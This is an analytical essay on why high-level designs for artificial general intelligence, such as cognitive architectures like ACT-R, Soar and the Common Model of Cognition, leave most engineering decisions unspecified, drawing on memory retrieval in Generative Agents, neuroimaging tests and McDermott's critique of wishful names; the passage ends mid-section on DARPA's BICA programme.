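# The gap between broad visions of general intelligence and the engineering needed to build them

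## What a high-level design specifies and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could deal with about as wide a range of problems as a person can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and many of them have begun with a high-level design, which names the parts of such a machine (perception, memory, planning, learning, action) and how they connect, without saying exactly how each part works. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures, the most detailed kind of design. The designs often resemble one another. Many never became programs, others worked only on toy problems, and others lost out to methods developed elsewhere.

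The gap between a design and a working machine is partly due to limited money and computing power. Much of the rest exists because the design doesn't describe the machine in enough detail. A diagram can be correct and still leave nearly everything undecided. Following one component from idea to code is the easiest way to see how much. Memory is a convenient example because almost every design includes it.

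### Memory as an aim, a box, a rule and a program

The most general kind of design is only a broad vision. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, said that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some schemes for doing this were "worth further study". A similarly broad vision for memory would be that a machine should retain what happens to it and use it later. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it is too general to program from.

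A cognitive architecture specifies more. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines it as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind, with knowledge and skills as the variable contents. ACT-R and Soar, two of the best-known architectures, both have a working memory for the current situation and goals, a procedural memory for how to act, and a declarative memory for long-term facts and experiences. This shared design leaves open details that a programmer needs to know, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) shows how the two differ on them. ACT-R restricts working memory to a fixed set of small buffers and copies a buffer's contents into long-term memory whenever the buffer empties. Soar does not limit working memory. It saves facts only on an explicit command, but it automatically saves snapshots of working memory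 in a separate store of episodes. Laird, one of Soar's creators, calls the two architectures very similar and adds that nobody can automatically convert a program written for one into a program for the other.

A mechanism does settle it, or most of it. It is a procedure specified closely enough to program: what it takes in, what triggers it, what it changes and how it fails. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, supplies both a box and a mechanism. The paper describes a simulated village whose inhabitants get their behaviour from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Its diagram runs from perception to a "memory stream", and from there to planning, reflection and action; according to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, Park regards that diagram as the team's main technical contribution. But the paper also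 states a rule. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a villager's experiences soon exceed it. Summarising all of them produced bland answers. So the program gives every stored memory a score and passes on the highest-ranked ones that fit:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms. Tidying a room gets 2, and asking someone on a date gets 8. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current query into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). It then rescales each quantity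 to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with every weight α set to 1.

The paper is just as specific about when a villager should reflect, or draw conclusions from its memories. Reflection begins once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The paper reports that without reflection, a villager named Klaus, asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, picked the neighbour he passed most often, a man he barely knew.

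The retrieval box doesn't determine any of these details. The paper itself acknowledges that "there are many possible implementations of a retrieval function", and *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, implements the same box with a different formula that matches memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. An exact rule can be copied, however, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories for language-model agents still use the village's scoring scheme.

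Even a rule this definite leaves work for the programmer. Mesa-LLM is a software library for simulations of this kind, and its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* credits the paper as its inspiration. The paper's stream keeps a comprehensive record, but the code by default holds 200 entries and drops the oldest when another arrives. Importance runs from 1 to 5. If all entries have the same score, the rescaling would divide by zero, so the code gives each of them the midpoint. An entry with an unreadable importance gets a 1. The code counts age from the moment of storage, whereas in the paper each retrieval resets a memory's age. The code also omits relevance, which a comment marks as pending. Without relevance, the ranking ignores the situation, so at any given moment a character would recall the same thirty memories whether the conversation concerned chemistry or a party. The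 program still runs, and it has a memory component where the diagram shows one.

Rosenbloom calls the choices that a high-level design leaves open "implementation details", which are needed to make a theory run but are not part of it. However, cognitive architectures rarely have a separate written design, so the boundary between theory and detail is unclear and the program itself ends up serving as the architecture.

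People can also agree on a concept while following different procedures in their thinking. Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, call this the pizza problem. One 18-inch pizza has an area of 254 square inches and two 12-inch pizzas together have 226, yet many people who know the formula for the area of a circle expect the two smaller pizzas to be more food because they count pizzas instead of comparing areas. Guest and Martin distinguish a framework, which is a set of concepts, from a theory, a specification and an implementation, and they class working memory, ACT-R and Soar as frameworks. On their account, software can run while the claim it supports remains too vague to test.

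### Shannon's proviso

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, argued at a 1961 panel discussion that if the brain is a machine, a computer can in principle imitate it (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). This is because a computer is a universal machine in Alan Turing's sense, able to imitate any other machine given enough memory. Shannon attached two conditions. The first was speed, since a machine that works through a description of another usually runs far slower than the original. The second, which he thought more important, was that someone must first be able to describe the machine, or the operation wanted, "exactly, and in all detail", and nobody could do this for the brain. Two years later he added that ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the number of neurons, would not help anyone who did not know how to connect them. John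 von Neumann had similarly observed in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that people understand natural organisms in much less detail than they understand the machines they build.

Because brains exist and computers are universal, a program for general intelligence is possible. But universality doesn't help in finding that program, so the remaining work is not only construction.

People don't have to write the whole description themselves, though, and it doesn't have to divide into named parts. Shannon suspected that machines good at pattern recognition would spread each function over many components, so that no single component had a simple job, and that people would find such machines very difficult to invent. A trained neural network is much like this. Its weights describe its computation completely, but a training procedure produced them, and no engineer could have written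 them by hand. Shannon's condition still holds in this case, but it applies to the training procedure, which engineers had to specify exactly, rather than to what a diagram of the mind would suggest.

### Missing specifications, missing methods and missing labour

When a component does not exist, it helps to ask what kind of thing is lacking.

A specification is missing if nobody has said what the component should do in terms a programmer could check. Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text. He was probably right, but a programmer could not begin from that sentence. A method is missing if the goal is exact but no known procedure reaches it with the time and hardware available. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but for decades no program could force it on a grandmaster. Labour is missing if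 the procedure exists but nobody has done the work. The pending relevance score in Mesa-LLM is an example. The paper defines the score, and Stanford's course *CS 222* set it, along with recency and importance, as a student programming exercise.

John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, had this difference in mind in 1977 when he said, in a remark that Muehlhauser traced, that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and the Einsteins first. A large budget reliably buys labour, including people to look for a method, but it can't guarantee that they will find one by a given date. Some gaps in a specification also show up only during what looks like routine coding. Guest and Martin noticed only while coding their pizza example that their formula could not handle an order with two different sizes, and they went back to change it.

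### Three ways for a design to stall

A design counts as stalled in any of three cases. It may never be built, meaning that no running program contains the parts that are supposed to make it general. It may work only in small domains, where its developers can list everything relevant. Or other methods may reach its goal, or get much closer to it, while its developers are still working.

Each design has to be judged by its own stated goal, otherwise almost anything counts as a failure. Laird notes that ACT-R's main purpose is to model human behaviour and Soar's is to build general AI agents, so a lack of general agents would weigh more heavily against Soar. Crediting a design with abilities needs similar care. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that programs built on an architecture often show only some of the abilities claimed in its theory, while other programs have abilities that the architecture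 lacks. For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that is not part of Soar.

Some cases fall between the categories. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the joint work of many simple agents, is among the "philosophical architectures" that Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out of their main list, though they included programs that drew on such theories. They also left out deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, because they judged that it solved practical problems and offered no unified model of intelligence. That description was fair in 2016, but within a decade language models, which came out of deep learning, were the most general AI systems in use, and many of the architectures on the list had been overtaken.

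### The main approaches

Symbolic AI represents the world in symbols and applies explicit rules to them, often of the form "if this holds, do that". Allen Newell, who shaped much of the work on cognitive architectures, equated minds with symbol systems, an idea Rosenbloom describes as still controversial. The approach suits planning and step-by-step reasoning. It copes less well with perception and a changing world, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos observe. J.C.R. Licklider described the underlying weakness in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960. Programmers had to foresee every alternative, and the whole process stopped when an unforeseen one arose.

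Expert systems are symbolic programs built for a narrower purpose. Their builders interview specialists in one field, such as medical diagnosis, and write down what they learn as rules. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to configure orders for its computers. By 1986, R1 was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. R1 succeeded at this task, but it was never a design for general intelligence.

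A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, so nobody has to state the rule that the network ends up following. In 1963, the simulated networks Shannon knew of had at most a few thousand units. He thought the research was important in the long run but expected few spectacular results for a decade or two.

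Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of writing. Developers now usually train them further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. A model on its own keeps no record of earlier conversations beyond the text it receives, so Park and colleagues had to build a memory around one. An agent harness is the software around a model that supplies memory and tools and repeats a cycle of acting and checking. It brings back some of the components shown as boxes in older designs.

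### A hypothesis drawn from selected cases

The idea that designers agree early and stall later is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is selective. Kotseruba and Tsotsos thought roughly three hundred architectures existed, found 195 in surveys, catalogues and searches, and kept 84. To qualify, a project generally needed an implementation, a practical application and several reviewed publications. Those criteria were a sensible way to keep the survey manageable, but anyone using it to count stalls would miss nearly all the designs that nobody built. Jerker Denrell described the same problem in business research in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, where observers study the firms that survived and draw false lessons about what made them succeed.

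Remembered failures are not representative either. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no timetable for human-level machines, and suggests that doubters may have had less reason than optimists to write about the question. The forecasts that later writers quote as embarrassments therefore overrepresent people who were willing to make predictions. The historian Thomas Haigh, as summarised by TWiT, argues that the story of a general collapse in the 1970s owes much to insiders at a few elite laboratories that lost funding. Modest projects that built what they set out to build leave little to retell. Famous cases can still show in detail where a particular design stopped and what it lacked, but they cannot establish how often designs stall.

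## Why different designs for general intelligence look alike

The claim that designers agree early is easier to check than the claim that they stall later, because several groups have tried to write down what designers agree on. Three of these attempts are especially useful to compare because the groups used different methods and produced different lists of parts.

### Three statements of a common design

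In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what they thought three cognitive architectures, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, had in common. Researchers now call the proposal the Common Model of Cognition. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, procedural memory and declarative long-term memory. The others communicate through working memory, though perception also connects directly to action. AAAI (2018), an association of AI researchers, announced a symposium on extending the model, building on what several working groups had done.

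Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore (2012), in *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence*, had earlier merged existing diagrams into one. Their chapter draws on the philosopher Aaron Sloman's high-level model of the mind, the working memory and repeating cycle of the LIDA architecture, Joscha Bach and Dietrich Dörner's Psi model of motivation, and a robotics model by James Albus. Deliberate reasoning and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) came from Goertzel's own earlier work. The source diagrams needed only light changes, so they were at least compatible. But this is an easy test to pass, because the merged diagram can include parts that only some of the originals have.

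Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), followed the opposite rule. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), he kept a component only if there was a case that it mattered to many of the fields that study decisions, including psychology, economics and control theory. He left out anything specific to our world, such as vision, objects, three-dimensional space and language, which left four components. Perception condenses the history of observations and actions into a "subjective state", a summary of the situation. A reactive policy uses that state to choose an action. A value function estimates how much reward will follow. A transition model predicts the next state for each possible action, so the agent can plan by simulating actions. The agent's goal is to maximise the total numerical reward it receives from outside.

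| Function | Common Model (2017) | Merged diagram (2012) | Model of the decision maker (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in the world | Perception | Perception | Perception |
| Acting | Procedural memory and an action component | Motivated action, from the Psi model | Reactive policy |
| Remembering | Working, procedural and declarative memory | Working memory, from LIDA, and long-term memory | Subjective state; no separate store of facts |
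| Judging outcomes | No separate component | Motivation, from the Psi model | Value function |
| Predicting and planning | No separate component | Deliberate reasoning | Transition model |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | No separate component | Metacognition | None |

All three designs have perception, a way of acting and some record of the present situation, but they overlap much less beyond that. Half of Sutton's components judge or predict outcomes, and the Common Model has no box for either function. The underlying programs may still have these functions. ACT-R and Soar, for example, both attach utilities, or estimates of usefulness, to their rules, so some of the judging takes place inside procedural memory.

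Other lists are longer. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) proposes a dozen elements, but warns that researchers may agree little on which to include and have no conventional level of detail for describing them. *A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI* (Sukhobokov, Belousov and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen functions, including ethical assessment, emotional management and a worldview. The designs therefore agree only to a limited extent, and the reasons for agreement differ from one part to another.

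### Functions that any agent needs

Some of the overlap is nearly unavoidable. A system that pursues a goal over time has to take in information and act on it. It also has to retain some information about what came before, unless the latest observation contains everything relevant.

The best evidence for this explanation is that fields with different subject matter arrived at similar parts under different names. Control engineers use "state estimation" for what Sutton calls perception. His value function was a "cost-to-go" function in control theory and a utility function in economics. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that the results of many experiments with rats could be explained if the rats formed a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. Such a map serves as a transition model, as differential equations do in engineering. These fields borrowed from one another, so their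 similarities aren't fully independent evidence, but control engineers didn't need Tolman's theory to find that a controller works better if it can predict.

However, a function can be necessary without being a separate component. In end-to-end learning, a single training process produces everything between observation and action. Sutton holds that perception and policy usually remain identifiable in such a system, but nobody had to design them as two parts. He also notes that a single agent rarely has all four of his components fully developed. Many useful agents evidently work without some of them, but most of those agents do only one kind of task, and a general agent might need all four.

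In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe make a narrower version of the argument, that any general intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that mirror its own tasks and surroundings. If they are right, designs meant for human surroundings should resemble one another more than general intelligence itself requires, and they would be a poor guide to what a machine built for another environment must contain.

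### Shared psychology and shared ancestors

Many designs divide memory into working, procedural and declarative stores because that division comes from the study of people, not because it is necessary. Sutton's model, which deliberately leaves out whatever makes people distinctive, doesn't divide memory this way.

Designs for general intelligence borrow widely from psychology. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found architectures that draw on fields as far apart as psychoanalysis and neuroscience. LIDA, one of the sources of the merged diagram, relies heavily on Global Workspace Theory, in which many specialised processes compete to broadcast their contents to the rest. The catalogue compiled by Sukhobokov and colleagues includes one design that follows Jean Piaget's account of infant development and another based on the psychologist Keith Stanovich's division of the mind into three levels. For their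 own design, they also examined their daily activities and, in their words, "listened to ourselves sensitively". Designers who do this are likely to produce similar lists, because they have similar minds and have learned the same everyday words for describing them. Their agreement could be good evidence about people, but it is much weaker evidence about what a machine requires.

Designers can also inherit an unsettled question when they adopt a familiar term, because a term that everybody uses looks like an agreed finding even when its users disagree about what it refers to. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the Common Model omits consciousness. They expect its proposers to reply that researchers have reached no consensus on consciousness. They call this a double standard, because there is no consensus on the nature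 of working memory either, yet it is at the centre of the model. Their point about working memory is fair, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

Shared origins explain more of the resemblance, especially in the Common Model. Laird and Rosenbloom developed Soar with Allen Newell. Rosenbloom later created Sigma, which he describes as an attempt to combine Soar-like architectures with probabilistic graphical models, networks that represent how likely facts are given other facts. Lebiere is a long-standing developer of ACT-R. Each of the three architectures therefore had a developer among the three authors. They knew the systems better than any outside reviewer could, but the agreement between Soar and Sigma should not count as two separate discoveries, because Rosenbloom worked on both.

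Other designs are linked in similar ways. The creator of EM-ONE, an architecture for common-sense thinking, drew on the work of both Marvin Minsky and Sloman and remarked that their architectures were alike in many respects. Sloman's work is also one of the sources of the 2012 diagram. The catalogue by Sukhobokov and colleagues lists Sigma and its redesigned version, PySigma, as separate entries.

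Surveys make the field look even more uniform because they mostly cover the same few designs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared 17 surveys, catalogues and search results and found that ACT-R, Soar, LIDA and a few others appeared in most of them, while the remaining projects got only brief mentions in online catalogues.

### A million designs under one diagram

A fourth explanation is that the labels are too coarse for anyone to disagree with. If a diagram has six boxes and researchers know ten mechanisms that could fill each one, the same diagram fits a million (10⁶) different designs.

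That count leaves out how the boxes interact. Suppose the diagram has ten arrows, and each could work in three ways: the sending box passes on its contents whenever they change, the receiving box asks for them, or both wait for a fixed cycle. This multiplies the number of possible designs by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, bringing the total to about 59 billion.

These figures count possible choices rather than working machines, since most of the combinations would probably fail and some of the others would behave alike. Even if only one in a thousand of the original million worked, a thousand different machines would still share the same diagram. Two designers choosing mechanisms at random would always draw that diagram, but they would match on all six mechanisms only once in a million tries.

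Ten mechanisms per box is not an extravagant assumption. Sutton asks that perception work recursively, which can be written as

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where the new state s depends on the previous state, the last action a and the latest observation o. The formula is more exact than a box, but f could be almost anything. Sutton's own examples of a subjective state include the last four frames of an Atari game together with the latest action, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, a set of predictions, and the activity of a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its own output back in). Engineers build these in quite different ways, and they break down in different circumstances.

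The Common Model's boxes also hide disagreements of this kind. ACT-R, as Bello and Bringsjord point out, has to fetch items from long-term memory into a buffer one at a time before its rules can use them, whereas Soar's rules can match anything in working memory at once. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* describes a dispute over procedural memory, which researchers associate with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In some computational models the basal ganglia act directly on the prefrontal cortex and in others they modulate its exchanges with other regions, but either mechanism fits a box labelled "procedural memory".

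Researchers also use the term "world model" while disagreeing about what counts as one. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton rejected the podcaster's suggestion that language models have the best world models yet built, replying that to mimic what people say "is not really to build a model of the ...". In his paper, he avoids the term for his own transition model because he considers much of an agent's model of the world to be in its perception. Researchers who put a world model at the centre of their designs, such as Yann LeCun, may therefore mean different things by the term.

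Bello and Bringsjord proposed a test of convergence that requires more than matching coarse labels. It involves writing a fact from primary-school arithmetic, that any number multiplied by 1 is itself, in the notations of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, then proving either that the three expressions are true under the same conditions or that each follows from the others. The 2017 proposal contained no such proof, and they argued that without one, lining up boxes and arrows does not establish convergence.

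This standard is strict and applies only to how the architectures represent facts, which is one part of what the Common Model covers. Two programs could write arithmetic differently and still organise perception, memory and action in the same way. But the proposers invited the comparison with physics by calling their proposal a standard model, and a modest version of the test is reasonable. If the architectures shared enough, a program could translate models from one into another. According to Laird, no program can do this for ACT-R and Soar.

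### Evidence from brain scans

The best case that the agreement is about more than labels comes from neuroscience. If the Common Model were only a set of labels, it would make no falsifiable predictions. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues turned the model into a claim about the brain and tested it on scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom were co-authors.

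The team first matched each component to a part of the brain. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease that used the same network, lists the matches: working memory goes with the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory with the basal ganglia, long-term memory with the hippocampus and the area around it, and perception and action with the sensory and motor cortices. The researchers then used a method called dynamic causal modelling, which in its simplest form is the equation

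dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity of the five regions, x represents events in the experiment, such as a picture appearing, and C is how strongly those events drive each region. The matrix A describes which regions influence which others. Each proposed wiring of the brain allows some entries in A to be nonzero and sets the rest to zero. The software adjusts the permitted entries until the predicted signals match the recorded ones as closely as possible, with a penalty for complexity, and the researchers compare how well the different wirings perform.

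Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six alternatives from neuroscience. In three of them, activity passed through the regions in a hierarchy from perception to action. In the other three, one region served as a hub and the rest communicated only through it. The Common Model did far better than all six, on each task and across all the tasks combined.

Two follow-up studies had similar results. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, repeated the comparison on 168 people who lay in the scanner without a task. The researchers had no experimental events to feed into the equation, so they used slow artificial waves instead. The Common Model again ranked first.

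Hake, Sibert and Stocco, in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, tried to infer the connections between brain regions from the data instead of assuming them. For each pair of regions, they tested whether one region's past activity helped predict the other's activity better than the other's own past did alone. The network they inferred agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, counting each region's influence on itself. It also had links from perception and action to long-term memory that the model lacks, which would make sense if the brain records what it has just seen and done.

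These results count against the view that the Common Model is empty, but they are less informative about whether it has the right parts. As Sibert and colleagues explain, the six alternatives contain the same five components and differ only in their connections. Five components allow 20 directed connections between them, and therefore 2²⁰, or slightly more than a million, ways to wire them. The original study compared seven. Hake and colleagues acknowledge that a better architecture might exist outside that set.

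*Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, a later paper by Steffen and Sibert, raised a more technical worry. The Common Model again won the comparison, this time in scans of 100 people doing a task about social understanding. Steffen and Sibert then compared its predictions for each region with a flat line at the average level of activity. The
 predictions were better than the flat line for perception in 94 people, working memory in 54, action in 45, procedural memory in 9 and long-term memory in 5. They were better in all five regions for only two people.

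The rival wirings did about equally well on this measure, and two of them had slightly higher averages. The Common Model also has somewhat more connections than its rivals. Steffen and Sibert think this might have given it an advantage if the penalty for complexity works badly when some regions barely respond. They suggest comparing the model with random networks that have the same number of connections.

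The researchers don't believe that their results overturn the earlier ones. The basal ganglia are small, deep and difficult to scan, and a region can take part in a task without its activity changing between experimental conditions. But the scans supplied the least information about the two memory components that most distinguish the Common Model from a simple account of sensing and acting. The imaging supports a broad pattern of communication centred on the prefrontal cortex, but not any particular mechanism for memory or learning.

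### The number of rival architectures

Researchers kept starting new programs instead of gathering around a few and improving them, which suggests that the common design does not settle most of the important questions. Of the 84 architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined, 49 were still active in 2016, meaning they had a publication or some website or code activity within the past year. The two reviewers found persistent disagreements about the architectures' goals, structure and operation. Symbolic designs were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, while most designs begun after 2000 were hybrids that combine symbols with methods closer to neural networks.

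There is less disagreement about general intelligence than the number of projects suggests, because only a few of them explicitly aimed at it. Others concentrated on attention or emotion, and some had a single application, such as composing music or inspecting surfaces, so their architectures can differ without contradicting each other.

The survey's criteria also make the designs look more alike. To be included, an architecture generally needed mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, so the architectures in the final set have these parts in common. A project that rejected the usual division of the mind would have been less likely to be included.

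No later survey has repeated the count on the same terms. The closest update is by Sukhobokov and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no systematic review after 2018. They started from two earlier reviews covering about 140 architectures, searched for newer ones and kept only those meant to lead to general intelligence, which left 42. Because they counted a narrower category, that figure does not show that the field shrank. None of the 42 had more than 60 per cent of the sixteen functions the researchers listed. How much this matters depends on whether a general intelligence needs things like a separate block for its worldview. Sutton's model would also do badly by this standard. Sukhobokov and colleagues concluded that the field needed another architecture, and they proposed one.

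## Components that are named before they are specified

A label on a diagram or a name inside a running program can hide how little its designer has decided. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this complaint about his own field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976).

### McDermott's renaming test

Programmers often named procedures and data structures after what they hoped the code would do, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he has to show, and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034", the kind of meaningless name that the programming language Lisp can generate automatically, and seeing whether anyone still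 believed that it performed some part of understanding.

Suppose an UNDERSTAND loop finds the verb in a sentence, looks up a template for that verb and fills in the blanks. Given "Mary gave John a book", it records a giver, a receiver and a gift. Renaming the loop G0034 doesn't change what it does, but people are then more likely to see it as a procedure for filling in templates, and to ask what it does with a verb that has no template or whether it can work out who has the book now.

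McDermott applied the same test to data. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* quotes McDermott's remark that if the second label becomes G1073, the statement "looks much more dubious". The program has no other information about happiness, so nearly all the meaning comes from the English-speaking reader.

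Renaming a working program doesn't change what it does. A sorting routine called G0034 still puts lists in order, and anyone can check that it does. The "reflection" component of Park and colleagues' simulated villagers can also be described fairly well without its name, because it has an exact trigger and the researchers could switch it off to see what difference it made.

McDermott also complained about programs that existed only as plans. He described a researcher who writes a first version, identifies its shortcomings and then acts as if identifying them were the same as writing the second version. But knowing that a program can't handle metaphors, for example, doesn't provide a procedure for handling them. The habit also holds back further research, because other people have little reason to work on a problem that somebody seems to have solved. McDermott admitted to making such mistakes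 himself, and at the end of the paper he described most AI workers as responsible people who did good work in a difficult field.

### Words with two meanings

McDermott's advice assumes that researchers could do without the suggestive names, at least long enough to test them. Philip Agre, who worked in MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory before becoming a social scientist, thought that the research depended on them. In *Bridging the Great Divide*, Agre (1997) argued that AI researchers need both the formal and the everyday meaning of a term such as "planning". They need the formal meaning to write the program and the everyday one to make the program seem like much of an achievement.

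A narrow program can seem to confirm a broad claim when the same word is used for both. A planner, in the formal sense, assembles a sequence of actions that should reach a goal and stores it as a data structure that works much like a computer program. But in everyday use, nearly any orderly behaviour can count as planned. A morning divides into dressing, having breakfast and answering letters, and each of these divides further. A researcher who has built a formal planner can therefore describe somebody's morning in the same terms. That description would fit almost whatever was going on in the person's head, so it is no evidence that people store and execute such data structures.

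Agre found the ambiguity already in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. Their definition of a plan covered any hierarchical process that could control the order of an organism's operations, but they never defined "process". They sometimes meant a simple feedback loop and sometimes a tree like the ones linguists use to diagram sentences.

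Agre thought the ambiguity harmed AI researchers themselves, and he didn't accuse anyone of deception. He thought it made alternatives hard for them to imagine. If somebody denied that people live by executing plans, the researchers heard a denial that behaviour had any coherent order.

Agre's own attempts at an alternative ran into similar trouble. He wrote RA, a program that moved toy blocks by reconsidering its situation at each step instead of making a plan and carrying it out. David Chapman, a fellow student, then wrote Pengi, which played a video game in a similar way with a more realistic model of vision. Agre later concluded that both programs had kept a conventional assumption, because they viewed their worlds from above, as if the whole scene were available at once. In RA's case, a drawing convention had hidden the problem. The blocks are labelled A, B and C, and the program uses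 the same letters as its symbols, so nobody has to specify how a machine would tell the blocks apart. Agre didn't regard either program as a failure. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masís (2014) judges that Agre's lasting contribution was more to make technical researchers examine their own assumptions than to provide a workable alternative.

### Names for products and tests

In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's argument in a list of four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfident predictions about AI. Another fallacy on the list is treating success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum towards general intelligence, a criticism she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The other two are expecting whatever is easy for humans to be easy for machines, and assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body.

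Her examples of wishful mnemonics go beyond the names inside programs. IBM's website stated that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages". David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go-playing program, described a point in one match when "AlphaGo thought it would win". The names of tests can also mislead people, because the tests cover only limited versions of the abilities they are named after, and a system can sometimes score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Machines had already beaten the human scores on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and one headline announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in understanding natural language.

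Mitchell argued that these words can mislead the public and unconsciously influence experts, even if they are meant only as shorthand and IBM's scientists know that Watson doesn't read as people do. The headlines support her claim about the public. Her claim about experts is plausible, but examples of experts speaking loosely can't show whether the words changed what they believed. Her paper also predates current language models, and her view that machines were still far from general abilities with language holds up much less well today than her point about names.

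The anthology *Mind Design* reprinted McDermott's paper in 1981, and its successor *Mind Design III* reprinted Mitchell's in 2023. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *wishful mnemonics* (2026), the phrase returned to discussions of AI in 2025 and 2026 through Mitchell's writing on reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. A glossary is thin evidence of how many researchers use a phrase. Reasoning models are still a good case for McDermott's test. Under a neutral name, the "reasoning" is text that the model produces before its answer. It is then an open question whether the answer depends on that text, as a person's conclusion depends on an argument. Researchers can investigate this by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

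### DARPA's attempt to design a mind

Vague names can also affect what a funding agency thinks it is paying for. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, commissioned a framework for judging cognitive architectures from the Institute for Defense Analyses. In *Integrated Cognition*, Rolfe and Haugh (2004) sorted the ingredients of human-level thought into six groups and ordered each group roughly by difficulty. One group, "unification", covers combining a system's elements to generate behaviour. It ranges from reacting, planning and pursuing goals to understanding, creativity and consciousness.

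If the last three were called G0004, G0005 and G0006, a reader could not tell from the list why one is harder than another, or whether they are separate things. Rolfe and Haugh offered the framework only as a starting point and acknowledged that many others were possible. But they also used it to assess more than fifteen architectures and systems, in collaboration with their designers. A designer could honestly say that a system had understanding in a narrow technical sense, and a DARPA official could take the word in its everyday sense.

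DARPA's Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme began in October 2005. *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* reported that its long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". The first phase, which DARPA expected to last about fourteen months, paid for theories of cognition, work matching mental functions to brain structures, and designs of architectures. In the same article, the researcher Richard Granger compared the programme to the invention of flying machines, which use the same aerodynamic principles as flying animals. Engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate a wing's lift, but the BICA teams still had to find the equivalent principles of thought.

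BICA's first phase had a budget of about 9.5 million dollars, according to *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007). A second phase was to produce and test the software over five years, at a cost of 50 to 100 million dollars. Because DARPA left most of the construction to this second phase, BICA shows unusually clearly how much a design contained before the main engineering began.

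### What the George Mason team specified and built

One of the teams, at George Mason University in Virginia, included Kenneth De Jong, Alexei Samsonovich and Giorgio Ascoli. In their final report, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008), they described their result as the specification of an architecture "capable of human-like cognition, learning and social behavior" in a wide range of situations set in virtual environments. They accepted that a credible specification "must go beyond a purely verbal description accompanied with abstract component diagrams", and parts of theirs did.

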